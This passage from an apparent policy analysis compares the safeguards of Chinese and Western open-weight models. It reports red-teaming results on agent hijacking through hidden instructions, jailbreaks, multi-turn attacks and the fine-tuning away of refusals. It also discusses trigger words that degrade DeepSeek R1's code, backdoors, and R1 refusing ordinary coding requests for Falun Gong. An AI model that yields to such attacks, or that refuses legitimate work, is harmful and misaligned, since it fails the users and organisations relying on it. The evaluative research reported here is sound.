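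The ratio depends heavily on which attacks are used. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that CAISI staff and British colleagues developed for that model worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25.

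No model can fail more than 100% of the time, so the Chinese model can be 12 times as vulnerable as the American one only if the American model fails at most about 8% of the time. For an attack that works on the American model 81% of the time, the Chinese model could be at most 1.2 times as vulnerable. The 12-fold gap therefore applies to the particular attacks tested, and it might be much smaller if an attacker tailored an attack to each model.

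DeepSeek would probably still rank lower under stronger attacks, though. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attacked agents based on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common.

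### Jailbreaks

Users want a model to resist agent hijacking because it harms them, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. When CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI explained its scoring more fully in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For that evaluation, staff wrote 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported results for the one that worked best. Other language models judged whether each response fully complied and measured how much of the relevant detail it contained. CAISI added the second measure because a jailbroken model may answer without giving any useful information.

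Neither measure shows whether a criminal could have used the answer. CAISI notes that its biology test, for example, assesses compliance and detail but not accuracy. A weaker model that gives wrong instructions would score as less safe than one that refuses, though those instructions might not help anyone do harm.

### Political narratives

Daily Security Review reports that, for the third test, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Evaluators checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Communist Party's positions. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models did.

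The underlying rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. V3.1's rate was about twice as high as the American models' in English and four to six times as high in Chinese.

Language made an even larger difference in CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Party's talking points on a topic that a model agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

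Results like these are more relevant to the argument about influence than the one about safety. A company in Mexico City that built a Spanish-language product on Kimi would pass on few of Beijing's views, at least on the topics CAISI tested. But the company might find those few hard to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the models' political guidance.

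### Openness, nationality and gpt-oss

CAISI compared DeepSeek's models, which are Chinese and open-weight, with four American models, only one of which, gpt-oss, is open-weight. The overall comparison therefore mixes differences in country of origin with differences in openness. For users who would switch because of restrictions on US open-weight releases, the most relevant comparison is between DeepSeek and gpt-oss.

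CAISI's summary gives a single jailbreak figure of 8% for the American reference models, with no separate score for gpt-oss. If the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, and it reached 32% only if the other three refused everything. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for American models, which would put gpt-oss at 12% or less. But Ticong also gives 95% to 100% for DeepSeek, which doesn't quite match CAISI's 94%, so Ticong's figures may come from a slightly different measure.

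If CAISI included gpt-oss in its average for American models, then gpt-oss, which is open-weight, resisted a common jailbreak far better than R1-0528 did. In that case, openness can't explain the whole gap between R1-0528 and the American models. The hijacking result doesn't support a similar estimate for gpt-oss, because CAISI compared DeepSeek with American "frontier" models, which may not include it.

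For ability, CAISI has published separate scores. It included them for comparison in the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation:

| Benchmark | Subject | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 42.2% | 36.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench | Hacking | 49.5% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 42.6% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 85.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
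| MMMLU | General knowledge, many languages | 77.7% | 82.2% | 87.7% |
| GPQA | Science | 71.2% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 82.3% | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 72.9% | 77.6% | 91.9% |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six. The American lead came mostly from closed models. On the two hacking benchmarks, gpt-oss did better, so someone who wanted an open-weight model for hacking would have lost some ability by switching to DeepSeek.

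The jailbreaking rates of 94% and 8% differ by a factor of about 12, as do the hijacking rates, but this doesn't mean Chinese models are 12 times as harmful per user. Malicious users can try another jailbreak or fine-tune the refusals away, so for them the ratio is probably much closer to one. The hijacking gap is more likely to last after a model is downloaded, because businesses have good reason to keep whatever resistance to hijacking their model has.

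CAISI tested DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than the company's own service, according to Ticong. That was the right choice for this question, since many users who switched to a Chinese model would run it themselves or through an American host. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service, and CAISI warned in the GLM-5.2 report that hosted versions might test differently, especially on security and safeguards.

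Developers of closed models may screen prompts and answers with separate software. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI left these protections on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. This reflects what customers get by default. But a company that downloads a model can add its own filters, so a careful business could reduce some of the measured gap.

The models' ages explain little of the 2025 result. R1-0528 was released in May 2025, only three months before GPT-5 and gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's V3.1, also released in August, was less secure than R1-0528. Later DeepSeek models may have better safeguards. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, though with serious gaps.

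### The Commerce Secretary's conclusions and the criticisms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself said, more mildly, that the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

Lutnick's conclusion was also broader than CAISI's evaluation, because "foreign AI" includes Mistral's models, which CAISI didn't test. In a post on X, Lutnick warned against letting adversaries control AI, but DeepSeek can't control a copy of its weights on someone else's server.

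Supporters of limits on Chinese models immediately cited the report. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the report confirmed that Chinese models in general "are easier to subvert". However, the safeguard results covered only three Chinese models, all made by DeepSeek.

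The fullest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored open models such as Dolphin. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "political hit piece". Some of the objections are stronger than others:

- **Too few open models.** Hartford argues that comparisons with Llama, Mistral and Falcon would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers than closed ones. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which Hartford calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak" without giving any measurements. But one open model from one company is a thin basis for a claim about American open weights, and many displaced users would have chosen Llama or Gemma.
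- **No older American models.** Hartford suggests that DeepSeek simply spent less on safety training, and that early American models might have done as badly. CAISI's own work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives this some support, since an American model less than a year older had failed 81% of the time against tailored attacks. That helps explain DeepSeek's weakness, but it wouldn't protect a business that used DeepSeek in 2025.
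- **Private benchmarks.** Outsiders can't reproduce results from tests they can't see. On the other hand, developers can't train on those tests either, and CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation showed how much that can matter.
- **Confusing the app with the weights.** Hartford says CAISI counted downloads of the weights while warning about national security, although weights run locally send no data to China. The objection is fair as far as privacy is concerned. It doesn't affect the jailbreak and hijacking results, which came from the weights.
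- **Only Chinese bias.** CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. The administration had told it to look for Communist Party narratives, so the results can't show which country's models are more biased overall.

Hartford also points out that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights.

CAISI later identified a problem with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges it had used to test the models' abilities. GPT-5 had found answers on the internet in three instances, which DeepSeek's R1 models never did. Three wrongly credited challenges would account for at most 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

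### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The summary covers ability and cost but gives no results for hijacking, jailbreaks or political narratives.

To estimate the lag, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

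*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore roughly 13 times V4's. V4 was closest in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

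DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested that V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's results were less favorable, largely because of the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96% to 97%, about the same as the best American models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46%, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

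The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the gap was widening, but CAISI's next estimate of it was smaller. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI had changed its benchmarks slightly between the two evaluations, which may explain part of the difference between its estimates.

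The lag CAISI reported between Chinese models and the best closed models is also weak evidence of what displaced users would choose, because they would compare Chinese models with the other open-weight models they could get. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. This supports the premise that the best open weights were Chinese, at least in mid-2026.

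The cost comparison also changed. In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that was neither much weaker than V4 nor much more expensive per token.

In the 2026 comparison, CAISI measured the total cost of tasks that both models solved, because token prices alone don't determine which model is cheaper to use. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged less for output, $3.48 compared with $4.50, and about a fifth as much as OpenAI for input the service had already stored. A model with higher token prices can also be cheaper to use if it needs fewer tokens. CAISI used the developers' own prices,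 and people who run V4 on their own servers or through another host would pay different amounts.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested safeguards again in its GLM-5.2 report, and the results were less clear-cut than in 2025. In the hijacking test, evaluators hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 public attacks they tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

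GLM-5.2 also refused most of the overtly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. The Chinese comparison models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, so CAISI eventually published some evidence on V4's safeguards. V4 appeared weaker than GLM-5.2 against both hijacking and jailbreaks.

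The clearest failure was in practical hacking work. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. None of the tasks had an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused in up to 300 messages per task. Security teams do the same kind of work to test their own systems, so a model that never refuses is useful to both defenders and attackers.

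The American models that CAISI lists for these tests, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are all closed. The report therefore does not show whether GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than those of the American open-weight models gpt-oss or Gemma 4, though it provides a good deal of information on differences between Chinese developers.

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment covers only hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks.

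K3 was much less capable at cyberattacks than the best American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit development, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the top American models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a way in.

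The evaluators switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions keep those safeguards on, so an attacker might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. But the same would be true of any American open-weight model with similar ability and equally permissive safeguards.

### What CAISI has stopped publishing

CAISI's public results cover different safeguards each time:

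| Evaluation | Hijacking | Refusals or jailbreaks | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | No | Hacking only | No |

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China Select Committee, complained about the missing narrative results in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration explicitly told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. He asked why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on these and whether it would test future models for them.

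The letter also described turmoil at the agency. One leader, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" and asked for an explanation. If the press reports are right, the published evaluations may not be representative of what CAISI has found. The unpublished ones could make Chinese models look better or worse.

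## Safeguards in Chinese and Western open-weight models compared

CAISI compared Chinese models mainly with closed American ones, so its results don't show what a user would lose by choosing Qwen over Llama or Gemma. Other testers have red-teamed open-weight models from several countries, trying the same attacks on each. Most found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, but their results don't show that Chinese open models as a group have weaker safeguards than Western ones.

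### Cisco's comparison of eight models

In January 2025, the American technology company Cisco reported a 100% success rate in jailbreaking DeepSeek. Columbus's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* lists that result alongside later findings against the company. Cisco's result shows that DeepSeek's safeguards failed, but not whether other open models' safeguards would have been more effective.

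Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, made a broader comparison for Cisco that November. They sent 1,024 hostile prompts to each of eight open-weight models, one at a time, and then had an automated attacker press each model over several messages. Another language model judged the responses. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Country | Single prompts | Conversations |
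|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | China | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | US | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On single prompts, the Chinese models failed 12.7% of the time on average and the American ones 11.2%. In conversations, the gap was wider (71% and 52%), but the American models ranged from 26% to 87%, a range that includes every Chinese result. Gemma has only 1 billion parameters, so few people would consider it a substitute for the much larger Qwen model. Without Gemma, the American average in conversations rises to 60%.

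Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities, arguing that Meta and Alibaba concentrated on ability and left customers to add protections, while Google and OpenAI added more themselves. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had described measures against malicious fine-tuning in their technical documents, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Yet Meta's Llama did about as badly as Alibaba's Qwen, so a developer's documents seem a poor guide to how its model behaves under pressure.

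Cisco sells AI security products and may benefit from alarming results, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank Llama below DeepSeek.

Cisco later ran similar tests on closed models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), conversational attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 73.4% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 24.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Users who switched to a closed American model because of a US restriction would therefore not always get one that resists attack better than Qwen.

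### Tests in 2026

Llama 3.3's ranking depends heavily on the test. It was second worst in Cisco's conversations but the best of five open models in *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026). That study asked each model for help with 140 harmful projects in seven areas, from human trafficking to surveillance, and repeated every request three times. Llama gave substantial help 16.0% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the next best model, Qwen 3. The DeepSeek model tested was one of the small ones trained on R1's output, with 32 billion parameters. Gemma 3 was both a test subject and the judge, which could have biased the scores, but when Llama rescored a sample of the other models' answers, the two judges agreed 95% of the time on whether a model had complied.

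In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks rarely worked on Llama 3.3 or Z.ai's GLM-4.7, but worked about 30% of the time on Meta's newer Llama 4 Maverick. One version of DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful answers to 11.7% of requests even without a jailbreak. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests models working as agents, Llama 3.3 had the worst result of 12 models, while GLM-5.1 ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude models. One plausible reason for Llama's uneven record is that it refuses openly harmful requests fairly well but follows its rules less reliably over a long conversation or when it uses tools.

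Most of these models were at least a year old by the autumn of 2026. The most relevant comparison of the newest large models is *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent.sh. It covers Nvidia's Nemotron and two Chinese models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a reference. On standard safety tests, Claude scored 95 out of 100, Kimi and Nemotron both scored 94, and DeepSeek scored 79.

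Superagent.sh then had an automated attacker design about 60 attacks for each model. Six worked on Claude, 27 on Kimi, 31 on Nemotron and 40 on DeepSeek. The difference between Kimi and Nemotron could be due to chance. These rates are high partly because the testers counted an attack as successful if harmful material appeared in the model's visible reasoning, even if the model refused in its final answer.

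*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four Chinese models, each on 9,415 question-answer pairs in Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers far more often than Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

The next table gives the rates for open-weight models from these five tests. The questions and scoring differ from row to row, so rates can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Date | What the rate measures | Chinese models | Western models |
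|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety Bench* | February 2026 | Harmful answers under jailbreaks | GLM-4.7: 2.4% | Llama 3.3: 4.3%; Llama 4 Maverick: 30.5% |
| Bugaud | June 2026 | Substantial help with harmful projects | Qwen 3: 39.8%; DeepSeek R1 32B: 50.5% | Llama 3.3: 16.0%; Gemma 3: 44.3%; Mistral Nemo: 57.4% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | June 2026 | Unsafe behaviour as an agent | DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro: around 50% | Llama 3.3: over 70% |
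| Ubicloud | July 2026 | Tailored attacks that worked | Kimi K2.6: 42%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 63% | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 49% |
| *Who Judges the Judges?* | September 2026 | Unsafe answers in Chinese | DeepSeek V3.2: 23.6%; Kimi K2.5: 28.4% | None |

*aiXamine* (2026) is one of two other evaluations that cover more developers. It ranks three American models, Phi-4, gpt-oss 120B and Gemma 4, as the strongest open models on safety, equal to or better than closed models. The Chinese model Qwen3.5 had nearly perfect scores on several of the tests but did markedly worse on two others.

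Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Only two deliberately modified models ranked below Mistral's two. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the same pilot, reports nearly 2,500 responses in total, or only about 90 per model.

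### Country, developer, age and size

Safeguards vary more by developer than by country. DeepSeek's models usually had some of the weaker safeguards, and Mistral's had the weakest of any unmodified models in the tests by Cisco, Bugaud and Tech Against Terrorism. OpenAI's gpt-oss did well in both tests that included it. *SciHazard* (2026), which tested 31 models on dangerous scientific questions, also found wide differences between developers. Among open models, Llama 4 Scout's answers were nearly as safe as those of the GPT-5 series, while those of Step-3.5-Flash, a Chinese model, were much more harmful. Among closed models, Grok gave the most harmful answers.

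Z.ai has the best record of the Chinese developers in these comparisons, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that its GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. Both findings about GLM-5.2 could be true if SaferAI's tasks looked like legitimate research.

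Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience to SaferAI's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly impeded AISI's hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither organization reported a comparison with an American open model.

**Model age** explains some of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved more safely as an agent than V3.2 did. Z.ai changed its practice in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But newer models aren't always safer, as Meta's two generations show.

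**Size** explains less of the difference in safety between models. In Bugaud's test, the largest model was the safest and the smallest was the least safe, but in Cisco's test, the smallest model, Gemma, complied with harmful requests least often in conversations. Bugaud also found that the subject of a request accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, compared with 15% for the choice of model. The five models together helped with 15% of the trafficking requests and 86% of the surveillance requests.

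None of these tests includes enough models to isolate the effect of nationality. If restriction led a user to switch models, the effect would depend on which two models they moved between. By Cisco's conversation rates, moving from gpt-oss to Qwen3 would more than double the failure rate, moving from Llama 3.3 to Qwen3 would leave it about the same, and moving from Llama to GLM would cut it by over two fifths. In the earlier worked example, Chinese models were twice as harmful as American ones. That ratio is plausible for former gpt-oss users but not for former Llama users, though failure rates are only a rough guide to harm.

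If the US restricted open-weight releases, a user who avoided Chinese models might well choose one of Mistral's, and Mistral's results in these tests suggest that this choice would not improve safety.

### Political prompts and insecure code

A model could harm its users by writing insecure code, as well as through weak safeguards. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

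CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1 and several other models on 50 programming tasks. The prompts for each task included 121 combinations of details that should have made no difference, such as the customer's industry and location. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 30,250 responses. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results. A language model scored the code, and in a sample checked by a person, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

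Without added details in the prompt, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1 was only slightly worse under ordinary conditions. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is 68 flawed programs out of 250, compared with about 48 at the normal rate.

With so many combinations, a few would show an increase that large by chance. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several, and mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. Those three subjects are unlikely to have stood out by chance. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the work in detail in its reasoning. The Western models almost never refused.

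CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It thinks it more likely that training the model to follow Communist Party values also taught it to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this affected unrelated tasks. The practical risk falls mainly on those groups. A Uyghur organisation that used R1 to build a website could expose its members' data, while a Brazilian retailer would probably see no difference.

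CrowdStrike also found the effect in a version of Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. This version's biases were often more extreme than R1's. A company that chose a Llama derivative to avoid Chinese influence would need to know what data the developer had trained it on.

A more serious possibility is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a model and that appears only in response to a secret trigger. CrowdStrike found that particular words make the output worse, which resembles a backdoor, but its findings provide no evidence of intent. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a backdoor in a major Chinese open-weight model.

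That is only limited reassurance. CrowdStrike could find its triggers because China's political sensitivities are easy to guess, but testers would be unlikely to guess an arbitrary trigger phrase. American weights have the same problem, though companies may have more reason to trust an American developer, or may at least find it easier to sue one.

### Ordinary users after download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whether it is Chinese or Western. Most companies do not want to, so the differences between developers' models still matter to them after download, especially in resistance to agent hijacking.

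The best evidence on hijacking across many developers comes from the contest CAISI helped to run. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed American models, and the 17-fold gap between them is larger than the 12-fold gap CAISI reported between DeepSeek and American frontier models.

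Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba took part in the competition, and none did worse than Gemini. They may still have been less resistant to attack than most American models. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Contestants chose their own targets and methods, so the attack success rates are less exact than those from a fixed test.

Ubicloud's figures on hijacking are smaller and less consistent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse than Kimi and Nemotron on the standard tests. But tailored attacks succeeded 11 times out of 12 against Nemotron, 9 times out of 15 against Kimi and 5 times out of 12 against DeepSeek. These results would have given an American company little reason to choose Nemotron over Kimi.

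Published results also may not hold for the version a company uses. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Qwen, would have to test them to find out how safe they are.

Companies can add their own filters and limit what an agent can do without approval, whichever country the model comes from. These measures take time and money, so a small firm is more likely than a bank to rely on the developer's safeguards.

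### Deliberate misuse and modified models

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can look for a version without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism tested two such models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models in the test, 57% of responses were full refusals. How often the original Qwen or Llama refused makes little difference to a person with access to these versions.

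*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, is the most detailed public account of how people produce and share models whose safeguards have been intentionally removed. The company searched Hugging Face for such models and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Related datasets and combined models brought the total to 12,360 repositories.

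Chinese models were the starting point for 38% of the repositories and Western models for 57%. Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese-based repositories and Llama for about half of the Western-based ones, so each was the starting point for roughly 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%.

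10a Labs attributes the rise to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. The most prolific producer that favoured Chinese models based 61% of its output on them, but two other leading producers based 83% and 69% of theirs on Western models. The biggest distributors copied both kinds without distinction.

Lambert and Brand's figures for ordinary derivatives support this explanation. Qwen's share of all new derivatives was 40% or somewhat more for most of the year to February 2026. If Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese group throughout, its share of new uncensored repositories was about 34% to 41%. People who remove safeguards therefore seem to choose Qwen about as often as other developers do, or slightly less. The comparison is approximate because the two counts treat copies differently.

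If American developers stopped publishing, the Chinese share would presumably rise further as older Llama models fell behind. But the Llama versions already published would remain available, and each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. A restriction on only the most capable models would have even less effect on this supply, because 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

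The study counted repositories rather than crimes. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used uncensored models. A language model classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, but nobody measured its error rate. The other projects could have had legitimate purposes, such as fiction or security testing. The search also left out Alibaba's ModelScope, where Chinese models may be more common.

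### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Since an abuser can modify any of these models, refusal rates are weak evidence of the danger of publishing one. A better test is how much a modified version would add to what people can already do with other open models. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability.

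According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the results to assess whether the modified model would reach what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it would not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

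Wallace and colleagues compared their modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was clearly better than all three on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, but at least one Chinese model matched or nearly matched it on each of the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with web access. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models."

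The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let *h*(*m*) be the most harm that an abuser could do with model *m* after modifying it. The added risk from publishing a new model *n* is then

added risk = max(0, *h*(*n*) − *H*),

where *H* is the highest value of *h* among the open models that already exist. If the new model scored 62 on some scale of harm and the best existing model scored 60, publishing the new one would add 2, even though 62 might be alarming in itself. If the new model scored 58, it would add nothing.

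All three models in OpenAI's baseline were Chinese, so the study comes close to measuring what a US restriction would have denied abusers in August 2025. In biology, that was very little. In the earlier comparison of average harms, *a* (the American model) and *c* (its Chinese replacement) would have been nearly equal for abusers.

The true difference may have been smaller still. Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the Chinese models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with them. Their value for *H* was therefore too low, so their estimate of the added risk was probably too high. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and SecureBio's tests didn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because those models came out too late.

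Small increases in danger can also add up. If five developers in turn each published a model 2 points more dangerous than the last, each increase would look minor, but the total would be 10 points. Chinese and American developers could each justify a release by pointing to the other's previous model.

The open models already available to attackers had improved considerably by the second half of 2026, particularly with Kimi K3, which CAISI found more capable than GLM-5.2 in a simulated attack. An American open model no better than K3 would add little for an attacker who could run either. But few individuals have the hardware to run K3, so a much smaller American model with the same abilities would still add some risk. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that attackers would also no longer need that hardware if a company offered a modified K3 as an online service.

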